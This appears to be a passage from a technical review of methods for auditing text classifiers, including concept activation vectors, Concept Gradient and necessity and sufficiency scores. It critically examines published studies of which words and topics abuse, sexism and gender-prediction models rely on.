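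A model with strong stereotypes can also have a low divergence. Suppose a model links every hostile sentence to the group it usually targets, giving that group a share of 0.19 and the other nine 0.09 each. The smaller set has ten probes for each of its ten groups, so every group's average is 0.10 and the divergence is zero. The divergence measures whether the model links hostile sentences in general to some groups more than others. A high share also doesn't mean that the model endorses the sentence. In a test with a factual probe, the word "Holocaust" correctly raised the score for Jews most.

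For the precision of the scores, Dutta and colleagues rely on Hoeffding's inequality. With *T* probes and *n* groups, all scores lie within ε of their true values with probability 1 − δ if

$$T\ge\frac{\log(2n/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

At 95% confidence, ε is about 0.17 for 100 probes and 10 groups, and about 0.06 for 900 probes and 20 groups. Both values are larger than the uniform share, which is 0.10 for 10 groups and 0.05 for 20. Guaranteeing the scores for 10 groups to within 0.01 would take about 30,000 probes.

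This bound is a worst case that allows a share to take any value from 0 to 1. If the attributions are changes in probability, the shares of ten groups stay between about 0.03 and 0.25, and the same inequality bounds the error at about 0.04 for 100 probes. But the inequality assumes that the probes are a random sample. The researchers picked the 100 probes by hand and chose the other 900 as the most representative stereotypes of each group, so neither bound is guaranteed to hold for hostile sentences in general. A bootstrap over the probes would at least show whether the ranking of groups depends on a few probes.

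## Measuring a model's reliance on a topic as a concept

Topic weights built from a lexicon miss a topic when a text expresses it without the words in the lexicon. "He put her in hospital again" is about violence, but a list containing "kill" and "attack" would match nothing in it. Gender is also hard to capture with a list. In *TaCo*, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) removed "he", "she" and other explicit gender words from short LinkedIn biographies, and a RoBERTa language model trained on them still predicted the person's gender with over 90% accuracy.

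An auditor can instead define a topic by example texts and measure how the model responds to what those texts have in common. Researchers call a topic defined this way a concept.

### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim et al., 2017) introduced concept activation vectors for image classifiers, and the same steps work for text. Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. To test how much an abuse detector relies on violence as a concept, the auditor collects a set of texts about violence, including some without violent words, and a set of random texts. The auditor runs both sets through the detector, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier on them to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector *v* is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the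 texts about violence.

The auditor then takes ordinary texts and calculates how the score would change if their activations moved slightly in that direction:

$$S(x)=\nabla h\big(a(x)\big)\cdot v$$

Here *a*(*x*) is the list of activations for text *x*, and *h* is the part of the network that turns these activations into the class score. Suppose the layer has only two activations and *v* is (0.8, 0.6). If one text has a gradient of (0.6, −0.2), the sensitivity is 0.48 − 0.12 = 0.36, so more violence would raise the abuse score. If another text has a gradient of (−0.3, 0.1), the sensitivity is −0.18, so more violence would lower the score.

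The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of texts with a positive sensitivity. If 70 out of 100 texts have one, the score is 0.70. A tiny positive sensitivity raises the score as much as a large one.

Even a meaningless set of texts produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random examples, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5. They also check what a vector represents by sorting new inputs by their similarity to it. When they sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes. An auditor can sort texts the same way. If the texts closest to a "family" vector are mostly about women, the vector probably measures gender as well as family.

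### Is negative emotion enough for an abuse label?

Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, used concept vectors to compare three public RoBERTa abuse classifiers, which they named after their training data: Jigsaw, Civil Comments and TweetEval. They tested whether the classifiers treat negative emotion as sufficient for abuse, flagging any text that contains it regardless of context. Words like "disgusting" are a fair sign of abuse, but people also use negative words to describe their own mistreatment, and a classifier that ignores context will flag those descriptions too.

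The researchers first built a challenge set from HateCheck. It has 140 hateful sentences, such as "[group] are disgusting", and 140 harmless ones that condemn such statements, such as "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." They calculated each classifier's accuracy at every threshold from 0 to 1 and subtracted the area under this curve from 1. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless sentences, the result depends only on the average probabilities of abuse that the classifier gives to each half:

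$$\text{False sufficiency}=\frac{1}{2}-\frac{\bar p_{\text{hateful}}-\bar p_{\text{harmless}}}{2}$$

A value of 0.5 means that both halves get the same average. TweetEval scored 0.50. Jigsaw scored 0.40 and Civil Comments 0.41, so the averages of their two halves differed by about 20 and 18 percentage points, respectively. A classifier that never flags anything would also score 0.5, so the measure needs a second check. Here, all three classifiers labelled most sentences in both halves as abusive over a wide range of thresholds.

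Building a challenge set takes work, so Nejadgholi and colleagues tested whether concept vectors lead to the same conclusion without one. They made concept examples by combining seven protected groups with 368 words for disgust and anger, and measured sensitivities on 2,000 tweets. Besides the usual TCAV score, they introduced one that includes the size of the effect:

$$\text{TCAV}_{\text{mag}}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X,\;S(x)>0}S(x)$$

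The table gives the results, with the averages for random concepts in brackets.

| Classifier | False sufficiency | TCAV score | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | 0.40 | 1.00 (0.7) | 0.04 (0.05) |
| Civil Comments | 0.41 | 0.67 (0.5) | 0.05 (0.00) |
| TweetEval | 0.50 | 1.00 (0.7) | 0.15 (0.01) |

For the Jigsaw and TweetEval classifiers, moving any tweet towards the concept raised its abuse score. The magnitude for Jigsaw was no higher than for random concepts, but for TweetEval it was far higher. Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that the Jigsaw classifier has learned the association but that its scores still depend partly on context. Random concepts are a better benchmark than 0.5 because their scores, shown in brackets, averaged 0.7 for two of the classifiers.

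A second experiment used unprotected groups, such as doctors and football players, and treated disgust, anger, sadness and fear separately. TweetEval again had the highest magnitudes and the highest false sufficiency, though for anger it was only just ahead of Civil Comments. Jigsaw had a higher magnitude than Civil Comments for all four emotions but a lower false sufficiency. Within Jigsaw, disgust had the highest magnitude of the four emotions and the lowest false sufficiency. The magnitude score was therefore enough to identify TweetEval as a clear outlier, but it is weak evidence for finer rankings or for which emotion causes the most errors.

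Nejadgholi and colleagues advise using the scores only to compare classifiers, not as absolute measures. Even comparisons can mislead, because the size of the scores, like that of raw topic weights, depends on each classifier's scale.

### Concept Gradient

A concept activation vector assumes that a flat boundary can separate texts with the concept from texts without it. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, drop this assumption. They train a second neural network, *g*, to predict how strongly the concept is present, usually by starting from a copy of the audited model *f* and retraining its later layers. They then combine the gradients of the two networks:

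$$\text{CG}(x)=\frac{\nabla g(x)\cdot\nabla f(x)}{\lVert\nabla g(x)\rVert^2}$$

With a single input number, the Concept Gradient is the change in the abuse score divided by the change in the concept score. If a small step raises the concept score by 0.02 and the abuse score by 0.01, the Concept Gradient is 0.5, meaning the abuse score rises half as fast as the concept score. With many input numbers, the formula gives this ratio for a small step in the direction that changes the concept score fastest.

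A concept activation vector has the same direction for every text, while the direction of the gradient of *g* can vary between texts. If *g* is linear, the two methods' scores have the same sign and differ only in scale.

In a test with artificial data, Bai and colleagues used concepts that were sine functions of the inputs, so they knew the correct answers. The mean squared error was 0.0036 for Concept Gradient and 0.035 for the best concept vector. They also ranked 112 attributes, such as bill shape and eye colour, for classifiers of bird photos. Concept Gradient's top 30 included about 98% of the attributes that the birds had, compared with 61% to 73% for TCAV. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an attribute can be present without the classifier using it. Changing how the scores were scaled made almost no difference, so the gain probably came from the nonlinear concept model.

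Overlapping concepts are a problem for both methods. Suppose *u* and *w* are two features of a text, the abuse score is *u* + *w*, insult is *u*, and obscenity is *u* + 0.1*w*. The Concept Gradients for insult and obscenity are 1 and 1.09 when measured separately, but −9 and 10 when measured jointly, because the abuse score equals −9 times the insult score plus 10 times the obscenity score. On the bird photos, joint measurement cut the share of attributes found from 98% to 31%. Separate scores are easier to read, but they count shared content more than once, so the auditor should not add them up.

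### Five concepts in a toxicity detector

In *Concept-Based Interpretability for Toxicity Detection*, Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) applied Concept Gradient to a RoBERTa toxicity classifier trained on 36,000 online comments. Their concepts were obscenity, threat, insult, identity attack and sexual explicitness, which human raters had already marked in the data. The classifier got 232 of 10,000 test comments wrong, flagging 71 harmless comments and missing 161 toxic ones. A RoBERTa concept model predicted the five concepts with an average accuracy of 89.6%, compared with 81.8% for a linear model. This suggests a nonlinear method is worthwhile here, although the RoBERTa concept model still missed almost half of the positive examples for two concepts.

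The table shows the average Concept Gradients.

| Concept | Non-toxic, correct | Non-toxic, misclassified | Toxic, correct | Toxic, misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscenity | −0.143 | −0.030 | 0.046 | 0.059 |
| Threat | −0.092 | −0.024 | 0.030 | 0.042 |
| Insult | −0.116 | −0.038 | 0.091 | 0.066 |
| Identity attack | −0.066 | −0.010 | 0.046 | 0.040 |
| Sexual explicitness | −0.109 | −0.021 | 0.055 | 0.020 |

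The signs make sense if each score refers to the comment's true class. Making a comment more insulting then lowers the "non-toxic" score if the comment is harmless and raises the "toxic" score if it is toxic. But concept activation vectors gave obscenity and sexual explicitness positive scores for misclassified non-toxic comments. Garg and colleagues suggest that the linear assumption causes this discrepancy.

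They also argue that the model's errors often come from "over-attribution", or relying too heavily on certain concepts. The table gives this little support. Obscenity and threat had larger scores in misclassified toxic comments than in correctly classified ones, but the other three concepts had smaller scores. In misclassified non-toxic comments, all five scores were less than a third as large as in correctly classified ones. However, these averages cannot settle the question, because strong effects in opposite directions can cancel. The study's formula averages absolute values, but the table contains negative numbers, so it evidently reports signed averages.

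Some concept names may also be mixed up. In the training data, 33% of comments are positive for obscenity and 49% for insult, but the concept model's test results reverse these shares. The shares for the other three concepts have also changed places. The general pattern in the table is therefore more trustworthy than any single concept's score.

In a further test, Garg and colleagues trained the model on only 4,000 comments, then retrained it after adding 1,000 generated toxic sentences that avoided one group of words linked to the errors. On 200 comments from another source, false alarms rose from 9 to 15, while missed toxic comments stayed at 9.

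### Necessary words and sufficient words

Sufficiency can also be measured for a single word. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) replaces the usual attribution with two scores, necessity and sufficiency. A word is necessary for a "hate" label if replacing it would remove the label, and sufficient if putting it into another text would produce it.

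Take two invented detectors. Detector A flags every text that contains "hate" or "women". Detector B flags only hateful statements about a social group.

| Text | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate women" | Flagged | Flagged |
| "I hate surprises" | Flagged | Not flagged |
| "I met women" | Flagged | Not flagged |

The word "women" is sufficient but not necessary for detector A to flag a text. Detector B correctly requires the word but does not flag a text for that word alone. Detector A flags every harmless mention of women, yet occlusion would give "women" a weight of zero in its decision on "I hate women", because removing the word would not change that decision.

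The formal definitions use texts *c* that are similar to the original. Let *a* be the word in position *i*, *a*′ a replacement, *y* the "hate" label and *y*′ the other label:

$$N=P\big(f(c_{i\leftarrow a'})=y'\mid c_i=a,\;f(c)=y\big)$$

$$S=P\big(f(c_{i\leftarrow a})=y\mid c_i=a',\;f(c)=y'\big)$$

The arrow means the auditor puts a different word in position *i*. Necessity (*N*) is the chance that replacing the word removes the label from a similar flagged text. Sufficiency (*S*) is the chance that inserting the word adds the label to a similar unflagged text.

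Balkır and colleagues estimate these chances by masking random sets of words and having a language model fill the gaps. They trained this model only on neutral texts because it might otherwise complete a sentence about Muslims with something hateful. "Muslims" would then look sufficient even though the detector was responding to the new words.

They trained two BERT classifiers on each of three datasets, one using "hate" labels and one using broader "abuse" labels. They measured the two scores on explicitly hateful HateCheck sentences, then checked the classifiers' errors on other sentences. The results for "Muslims" were as follows.

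| Dataset and label | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harmless mentions of Muslims flagged | Abuse of individuals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% | 15% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% | 72% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.91 | 0.74 | 78% | 18% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% | 28% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.97 | 0.88 | 82% | 0% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.82 | 0.88 | 96% | 61% |

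High sufficiency indicates that a classifier is over-sensitive to a group, meaning that it flags harmless sentences because they mention the group. The Davidson abuse classifier had by far the lowest sufficiency for "Muslims" and flagged the fewest harmless mentions. The Founta hate classifier had a sufficiency of only 0.29 for "women" and flagged 2% of harmless mentions.

Low necessity indicates under-sensitivity, meaning that the classifier's predictions depend too little on whether the target is a protected group. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity and flagged 72% of insults against individuals and 37% of hostile remarks about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower." An abuse detector should flag insults against individuals, but a hate speech detector should not, and neither should flag hostile remarks about objects.

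Two classifiers can give a word similar attributions but flag harmless mentions at very different rates. The average SHAP value for "Muslims" was 0.39 in the Founta abuse classifier and 0.37 in the Davidson one, but the Founta classifier flagged 78% of harmless mentions and the Davidson classifier flagged 22%. Across all six classifiers and both groups, the share of harmless mentions flagged correlates at about 0.95 with sufficiency and 0.76 with SHAP. These correlations come from only 12 data points based on simple template sentences, so the gap between them could be smaller on real comments.

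### Discovering and hiding concepts

All these methods require the auditor to choose a concept or word in advance, whereas concept discovery finds concepts in the model's activations. Jourdan and colleagues arrange the final-layer activations of all the texts in a table *A*, one row per text, and approximate it as the product of two smaller tables, *A* ≈ *UW*. Each column of *U* is a discovered concept. They vary one column at a time and measure how much this changes the predicted occupation and the gender predicted by a second classifier. They then remove the concepts that matter most for gender relative to occupation.

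Discovered concepts don't always fully separate gender from occupation. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes 18 concepts in a DistilBERT model that predicts occupations from biographies. One contained words like "she" and "his", and another combined gender with professions that employ mostly men or mostly women. The concept that mattered most for occupation had an importance of about 17% for gender, so removing it to reduce gender information would also remove useful information about occupation.

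In *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing one discovered concept makes a classifier fairer. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of web biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 occupations (399,423 biographies in the version in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, 2025). They trained BERT to predict occupation, then looked for concepts that explained its uncertain predictions among the people it classified as physicians. The most important concept responded to female pronouns, but also to "co-founder" and "sleep medicine specialist". Its correlation with gender was 0.3, the highest of any concept, but this corresponds to only 9% of the variation in gender.

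Removing the concept changed some predictions, mostly for professors and chiropractors whom the model had wrongly classified as physicians. It improved equalized odds, a measure of differences in error rates between groups, by only 0.0027. Correcting every false "physician" prediction would have improved it by 0.0069, so removing the concept achieved about 39% of the possible improvement for that occupation. Roberts and colleagues did not compare this improvement with the effect of removing another concept, so it may not have come from removing the gender information.

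Concept hiding requires only the model's outputs. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to locate a concept in an image, covers that area and measures how much the prediction changes. In tests on six combinations of dataset and image classifier, its scores correlated with reference values at 0.26 to 0.62, compared with 0.03 to 0.32 for TCAV. The reference values also came from covering parts of the images, which may favour this method. Hiding a tie made captions less male in nine of ten image-captioning models, and hiding a cake made them less female in seven.

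The method cannot handle abstract concepts such as happiness, because they have no location to cover. The same problem arises in text when a topic is spread over a whole sentence. An auditor could have a language model rewrite the text without the topic, but the rewrite might change other things too.

### The costs of testing concepts

A concept vector depends heavily on the examples used to compute it. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) found that the choice of negative examples can substantially change what a vector means in a skin cancer classifier. Nejadgholi and colleagues used only short sentences of the form "[group] are [adjective]" as concept examples and random texts as negative examples, so their vector may partly represent short, blunt statements. Using negative examples with the same sentence form but neutral adjectives would remove this difference.

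Concepts can also be entangled, so that a vector trained for one concept also responds to another. If most of the example texts about family are about women, a high score for family may really reflect gender. Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking how similar the vectors of related concepts are. The auditor can also choose positive and negative examples with the same share of texts about women, or use Kim and colleagues' relative vectors. These use examples of a second concept in place of random texts, so the auditor can test whether a text moves towards family or towards work.

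The choice of layer matters too. Nicolson and colleagues show that vectors for the same concept in different layers can affect the output differently, and they advise testing several layers. For Concept Gradient, Bai and colleagues retrain one more layer at a time, starting from the end of the network, until the concept model's accuracy stops improving.

Concept activation vectors, Concept Gradient and concept discovery all require access to the model's activations, and the first two also need its gradients. An auditor who can only send texts to a commercial service and read the scores cannot use them. An auditor can estimate necessity and sufficiency from the predicted labels alone, but Balkır and colleagues used an average of about 100 altered texts per word to do so.

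## What published audits have found about gender, family, violence and sex

Audits of very different texts have found words about war and combat associated with men. Their results on family are mixed, and sexual words stand out mainly in a model that detects sexism. Most of the audits below rank individual words and do not total the attributions for each topic, so they can show that a few words about war had strong attributions, but not how much of the model's behaviour those words explain.

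### War, love and family in models that predict gender

The sharpest contrast came from an audit of Calderón's plays, in which the classifier associated words about love and friendship with female characters and words about war with male characters. Keith and colleagues trained and tested BETO, a Spanish version of BERT, on the lines of 1,021 male and 494 female characters. They explained its predictions with integrated gradients and listed the twenty word pieces with the strongest average attributions for each gender. But the four words about combat on the masculine list occur only five times in total in the evaluation texts, which is too few to say much about violence as a topic.

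Grammar probably explains part of the feminine list. It contains the feminine forms of the Spanish words for "tired", "desperate", "contented" and "jealous", which Keith and colleagues take as a sign that Calderón depicted women as emotional. A woman who calls herself tired in Spanish says *cansada* and a man says *cansado*, so the ending reveals the speaker's gender even if both describe themselves as tired equally often. The researchers considered removing such forms but worried that automatic removal would introduce inconsistencies. Giving both forms the same neutral ending before training would test whether the words keep their weight.

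The cues are also unevenly spread. The model's F1 score fell from 0.83 for whole plays to 0.70 for single scenes and 0.68 for single utterances. Keith and colleagues then combined the predictions for each character's scenes in two ways. Counting each scene as one vote gave an F1 score of 0.49, while taking the geometric mean of the probabilities gave 0.81. For a gender *g* and a character *c* with *x* scenes, the geometric mean is

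$$p(g\mid c)=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{x}p(g\mid i)\Big)^{1/x}$$

Suppose the model gives a character's three scenes probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.95 for "female". A majority vote labels the character male, two to one. Comparing geometric means labels the character female, by 0.58 to 0.25, because the one confident prediction outweighs the two near 0.5. The large gap between the two methods suggests that a minority of scenes contain most of the evidence. An auditor who averages attributions over every scene will mix those few strong cues with many that mean little.

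The researchers also tested the model on five female characters who dress as men, all of whom they kept out of the training data. In *La hija del aire II*, the model predicted "male" for Queen Semíramis in every scene where she disguises herself as her son and "female" in the rest of the play. It also predicted "male" in 14 of the 21 scenes of Claridiana, who stays in disguise throughout *El castillo de Lindabridis*. The model evidently responds to how a character talks in a particular scene. Grammar may also contribute, since a woman posing as a man would presumably use masculine forms for herself.

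Buet and colleagues averaged the LIME weights for each word that occurred at least nine times in speech from French reality television. "Famille" and "amour" were among the ten words that pointed most strongly to men, contrary to the stereotype that links family with women. The women's list was mostly pronouns, forms of "to have" and fillers such as "euh". But the test material was only about an hour of speech, so a few conversations could have put "famille" on the men's list.

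*Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (Alexander, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studied 8,992 letters for applicants to an American anaesthesiology residency programme. The researchers replaced applicants' names with placeholders and changed explicitly male words to their female counterparts, such as "he" to "she". DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, identified the applicant's gender in 99.9% of the letters when only the names were hidden. After the researchers also changed the male words and retrained the model, its accuracy fell to 63%.

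One audit of letters averaged the SHAP values of words that occur at least 20 times to see which cues remained. "Children", "humanitarian", "delightful" and "wonderful" pointed to women, while "military", "combat", "respectful" and "humble" pointed to men. These words may describe medical careers rather than reflect the familiar contrast between family and violence, since "combat" could refer to service as an army medic and "children" to patients. "Pediatric" was also more typical of women's letters. A topic lexicon that put "children" under family would hide this ambiguity.

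Alexander and colleagues also came close to a proper topic audit. They used software to group the letters' sentences into 251 topics, then trained a random forest to predict gender from which topics a letter contained. Its macro F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for the two genders) was 0.55, compared with 0.58 for DistilBERT, which used the words themselves. Much of the weak signal may therefore come from the letters' topics, although some of the 251 topics could be kinds of praise. They calculated SHAP values for the topics but published them as a plot with one dot per letter, so the study has no total for family or violence either.

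### Removing the remaining cues from the letters

Alexander and colleagues next tested how well the models performed without the words that SHAP had identified. They took the top ten nouns, verbs and adjectives for each gender, hid them in all the letters and retrained the models. They repeated this with words chosen by TF-IDF, which depends only on word counts. The table gives accuracy first and macro F1 second.

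| Model | Explicit gender words changed | Top SHAP words also hidden | Top TF-IDF words also hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 63.3%, 0.577 | 59.7%, 0.550 | 61.0%, 0.563 |
| RoBERTa | 61.0%, 0.553 | 58.5%, 0.550 | 55.5%, 0.530 |
| Llama 2 | 61.2%, 0.561 | 69.0%, 0.408 | 68.5%, 0.407 |

Llama 2's macro F1 fell the most, by 15 points, but the model had almost certainly stopped distinguishing letters about men from letters about women. Its accuracy rose to 69%, which is also the share of letters about men. A model that always predicts "male" would have that accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.41. The other two models still detected a weak signal after the same treatment, which suggests that Llama 2's retraining failed and that hiding the words did not remove all the evidence of gender.

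The small drops for DistilBERT and RoBERTa are hard to interpret. The test set contained only about 900 letters, so a difference of two or three points could be chance. The study also lacks a control that hides the same number of randomly chosen words, and hiding that many words of any kind might make the letters harder to classify.

Hiding the word "leadership" changed about nine of DistilBERT's predictions from male to female and three from female to male, so Alexander and colleagues conclude that the model associated the word with men. Yet "leadership" was slightly more typical of the women's letters. The model may have been influenced by the surrounding words, or too few predictions may have changed to show a real pattern.

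### Words behind stereotype and sexism predictions

Some audits examine models that detect stereotypes or sexism, whose labels already concern gender. In *An Explainable Approach to Understanding Gender Stereotype Text*, Jeyaraj and Delany (2024) trained BERT on three datasets of about 2,000 to 4,600 texts to separate texts that express a gender stereotype from texts that contradict one. On average, the models identified between 70% and 78% of each class correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

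For each text, they selected the three most influential words and grouped them by part of speech and sentiment instead of topic. Adjectives and verbs were more common among these words than in the datasets as a whole, while nouns were less common in two of the three datasets. For "She liked to bake cookies and pies all day", the top words were "she", "liked" and "bake", so a family lexicon of nouns such as "mother" and "kitchen" would miss all three.

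Jeyaraj and Delany also looked up the sentiment of the influential adjectives and verbs in a lexicon. The words behind stereotypes about men were more positive than those behind stereotypes about women. In texts that contradicted a stereotype, the words were mostly positive for both genders.

The way they measured influence casts doubt on these results. Their formula divides a word's attention score by its SHAP value:

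$$\text{influence}(w)=\frac{\text{attention}(w)}{\text{SHAP}(w)}$$

If two words both have an attention score of 0.10, one with a SHAP value of 0.50 gets an influence of 0.2, while one with a SHAP value of 0.01 gets an influence of 10, although it hardly affected the prediction. A negative SHAP value makes the influence negative. If the researchers applied the formula as printed, many of their "influential" words may have had little effect on the model, and the findings about sentiment and parts of speech need checking with an ordinary attribution score.

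The model wrongly labelled "She is outside doing yard work" as a stereotype. The stereotype is that men do yard work, so the correct label depends on the combination of person and activity. An audit that weights "she" and "yard work" separately cannot show whether the model has learned such combinations.

The strongest evidence about sexual words comes from *Lexicools at SemEval-2023 Task 10*, Nakwijit, Samir and Purver's (2023) entry in a competition to detect and categorise sexist posts. They trained BERT to tell sexist posts from others, with an F1 score of about 0.80, and averaged each word's SHAP values over the training data. They used the highest-scoring words to build a lexicon for each of four categories: threats, derogation, animosity and prejudiced discussion. Slurs and sex-related slang about women were the most common words in every category. They list the words but do not calculate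 their share of the total attribution.

Sexual slurs dominated even the list for threats, and its ten highest-scoring words included no verb such as "kill" or "hit". The SHAP values came from a BERT model trained only to detect whether a post was sexist, and the researchers assigned the words to categories afterwards. That task did not require the model to give weight to words that distinguish a threat from an insult, so the absence of violent verbs does not mean that violence is unimportant in sexist threats. An auditor who wants to know how violence affects the detection of threats should explain a model trained to detect threats.

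Nakwijit and colleagues checked how much information the word scores contain by building a classifier that adds them up. With four categories, its F1 score was 0.45, compared with 0.57 for BERT. With eleven finer categories, it did slightly better than BERT, at 0.32 against 0.27. The researchers had first expanded the lexicon using another language model. With the original lexicon, the classifier scored only 0.27 on four categories and 0.12 on eleven.

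The sexism detector reasonably gives slurs a large weight, but it seems to make too little use of what the post says about them. When the researchers added or removed negations in more than 100 posts, the predictions rarely changed, so the model may flag people who object to a slur. Its lexicon also contains "hahaha", "bubblegum" and "#uniteamerica". The researchers warn that such words may reflect peculiarities of the training data and that the lexicon needs testing on other datasets.

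### When topic or setting stands in for gender

A problem in most of these studies is that the men and women in the data differ in more than gender. Suppose women wrote 80 out of 100 posts about shoes. A model that uses only the topic will label all 100 posts "female" and misclassify the 20 that men wrote. An audit will give "shoes" a strong feminine weight even if men and women write about shoes in the same way.

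Chen, Roth and Falenska (2024), in *What Can Go Wrong in Authorship Profiling*, found a milder version of this error in online conversations. They grouped the conversations into 100 topics and compared the topics with the mistakes of a RoBERTa model that predicted the author's gender. The model was more likely to misclassify men as women when the men wrote about shoes, handbags or furniture, which women discussed more often, and to misclassify women as men when the women wrote about topics more common among men. It also made errors in both directions on broad subjects such as marketing and love, so topic was not its only cue.

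The setting can also affect which words a model associates with gender. Buet and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a model trained on 100,000 segments of Japanese television news. The model associated words for the market, parliament, elections and government with men, and "snow", "rain", "sunny" and "morning" with women. The researchers explain that the programmes themselves associate men with politics and women with the weather. The weights reflect who presents which part of the news, so they don't show how a man and a woman would describe the same election.

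Honig recounts a similar case from the British National Corpus, in which the linguist Paul Baker found clear differences between men's and women's speech. But most of the recordings of men were made at work, and most of those of women at home. A gender classifier trained on them could learn to associate "meeting" with men and "kitchen" with women only because of where people were recorded.

The listener's gender can also affect how people speak. Honig cites an older study by Brouwer and colleagues that found no significant differences between male and female speakers, but did find differences depending on whether they were talking to a man or a woman. In the Calderón results, "Majesty", "Emperor" and "Governor" were among the most masculine words and "ladies" was among the most feminine. Keith and colleagues interpret this as evidence that characters mostly talk to others of their own gender.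 The weights of these words may depend more on the listener than on the speaker.

An auditor can reduce the problem by training and testing within a single setting, such as political news or speech recorded at work. If "family" keeps its weight within each setting, the setting is a less likely explanation. Keith and colleagues suggest masking the uninteresting words, retraining the model and seeing which cues it uses next. For instance, they could mask all titles and check whether the words about war still rank near the top.

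### Weak classifiers

Attribution methods rank words for any model, even one that has learned almost nothing, so the auditor should compare the model's accuracy with that of a simple guess before reading the ranking. In the table, the guess is always the more common gender in the data. The two genders are equally common in the last two datasets, so the guess is right half the time there.

| Texts | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the guess |
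|---|---|---|
| Recommendation letters (DistilBERT) | 63% | 69% |
| French reality television | 62% | 60% |
| Japanese news | 64% | 50% |
| Dutch children's stories (average of ten models) | 63% | 50% |

The Calderón model beats the guess by a much wider margin. Its F1 score of 0.83 may be slightly too high, though, because the scores that Keith and colleagues report for men (0.87) and women (0.70) average only 0.79.

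Accuracy alone understates how well the letters model did. It correctly identified 40% of the women and 74% of the men, an average of 57%, whereas guessing without reading the letter would average 50%. It had learned something about gender, but the evidence was weak. Alexander and colleagues describe its performance as "well above chance", which is fair only if chance means a coin flip. Their abstract also mentions an accuracy of up to 68%, but among the models trained on the altered letters, only the two failed versions of Llama 2 came close.

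Buet and colleagues use P4, the harmonic mean of the F1 scores for men and women, so a model that always chooses the same gender scores zero. Their best models scored 55 on French news, 59 on themed radio programmes and 61 on reality television. On Japanese news, increasing the training set from 5,000 to 100,000 segments raised the score only from 60 to 62.

They also tested whether the explanations agreed with the model's predictions and with the speakers' actual gender. For each segment, they added up the attributions and treated a positive total as a prediction of "male". In the 117 segments of reality television where the model was at least 70% confident, the totals from integrated gradients always agreed with the model's prediction. But agreement with the speaker's actual gender never rose above 70 on the P4 scale, even for the most confident predictions, so an explanation can match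 the model's prediction when that prediction is wrong.

The Dutch children's stories show how selecting the best model can make a weak result look strong. The model that Honig explained had an F1 score of 0.79, but the ten models trained on the 240 stories averaged 0.56. Honig had also switched to another random seed after poor results in the first three tests. The best model's explanations linked adventure and fantasy to boys, and personal relations, feelings and female characters to girls. When Honig added stories by children of unknown gender, feelings disappeared from the girls' list and technology appeared on the boys' list. The analysis of this larger set relied on the model's guesses about whether a boy or a girl had told each story.

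A simple control for weak classifiers is to shuffle the gender labels, retrain the model and rank the words again. Any pattern in the new ranking comes from chance. If the lists from the shuffled labels look as coherent as the originals, the originals are poor evidence of a difference between men and women.

### Analysts who find what they expect

Stereotypes are easy to recognise in a list of words. Honig summarises a warning by Corina Koolen and Andreas van Cranenburgh that researchers attribute differences to gender too quickly. When a result agrees with common knowledge, researchers often stop looking for other explanations, and they may pay less attention to results that do not fit.

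Keith and colleagues conclude that Calderón's women are more concerned with the domestic sphere and his men with the military one. The masculine list supports the claim about men, but none of the twenty most feminine word pieces refers to a relative, a room or a household task. The feminine list does include love and friendship, but nothing in it connects them to the home.

In their study of French television, Buet and colleagues note that women used more personal pronouns, in line with earlier research. They do not comment on "famille" and "amour" in the men's list, which contradict a more familiar stereotype. Both results come from the same model and the same hour of speech, so there is little reason to trust one more than the other.

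An analyst can also explain opposite results equally easily. Jeyaraj and Delany looked at explicitly gendered words, such as "he" and "mother", among the most influential words. These more often concerned men in texts that expressed a stereotype, and women in texts that contradicted one. The researchers link the first result to the tradition of depicting men as powerful and the second to growing awareness of bias against women. Either explanation could be right, but they tested neither. In one of the three datasets, the texts themselves have the same imbalance, with more that express stereotypes about men than about women (34% against 30% of all texts) and fewer that contradict stereotypes about men than about women (16% against 20%).

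Naming the topics is also open to interpretation. Honig placed the Dutch words for "brute", "to rob" and "cursed" under adventure and fantasy. Someone looking for violence could have put the first two under violence and reported that the classifier associated violence with boys. To guard against this, an auditor can choose the topic lists before seeing any weights, or have someone name the topics without knowing which gender each list belongs to. Publishing the full ranking also lets readers look for words that contradict the conclusion.

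### Why a description of a corpus can still be useful

Confounding is a serious objection to the claim that men and women use language differently, but it matters less when the claim is about a particular collection of texts. Buet and colleagues, who cite a French regulator's report that women had only 36% of the speaking time on television and radio, want to help researchers study how the media portray men and women. Those researchers can use the finding that men in the collection talk about elections and women about snow. The division of roles is part of what they want to measure, so controlling for it would remove the finding.

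The same applies to Calderón. Scholars have studied a small number of the plays closely, and Keith and colleagues wanted to know whether the patterns those scholars found hold across all the secular plays. The answer does not depend on how real men and women spoke in seventeenth-century Spain. The model also helped correct the corpus. Among its most confident mistakes, the researchers found three characters whose gender the corpus had recorded incorrectly. Honig says that Koolen and van Cranenburgh, despite their warnings, also consider gender differences in cultural works worth studying.

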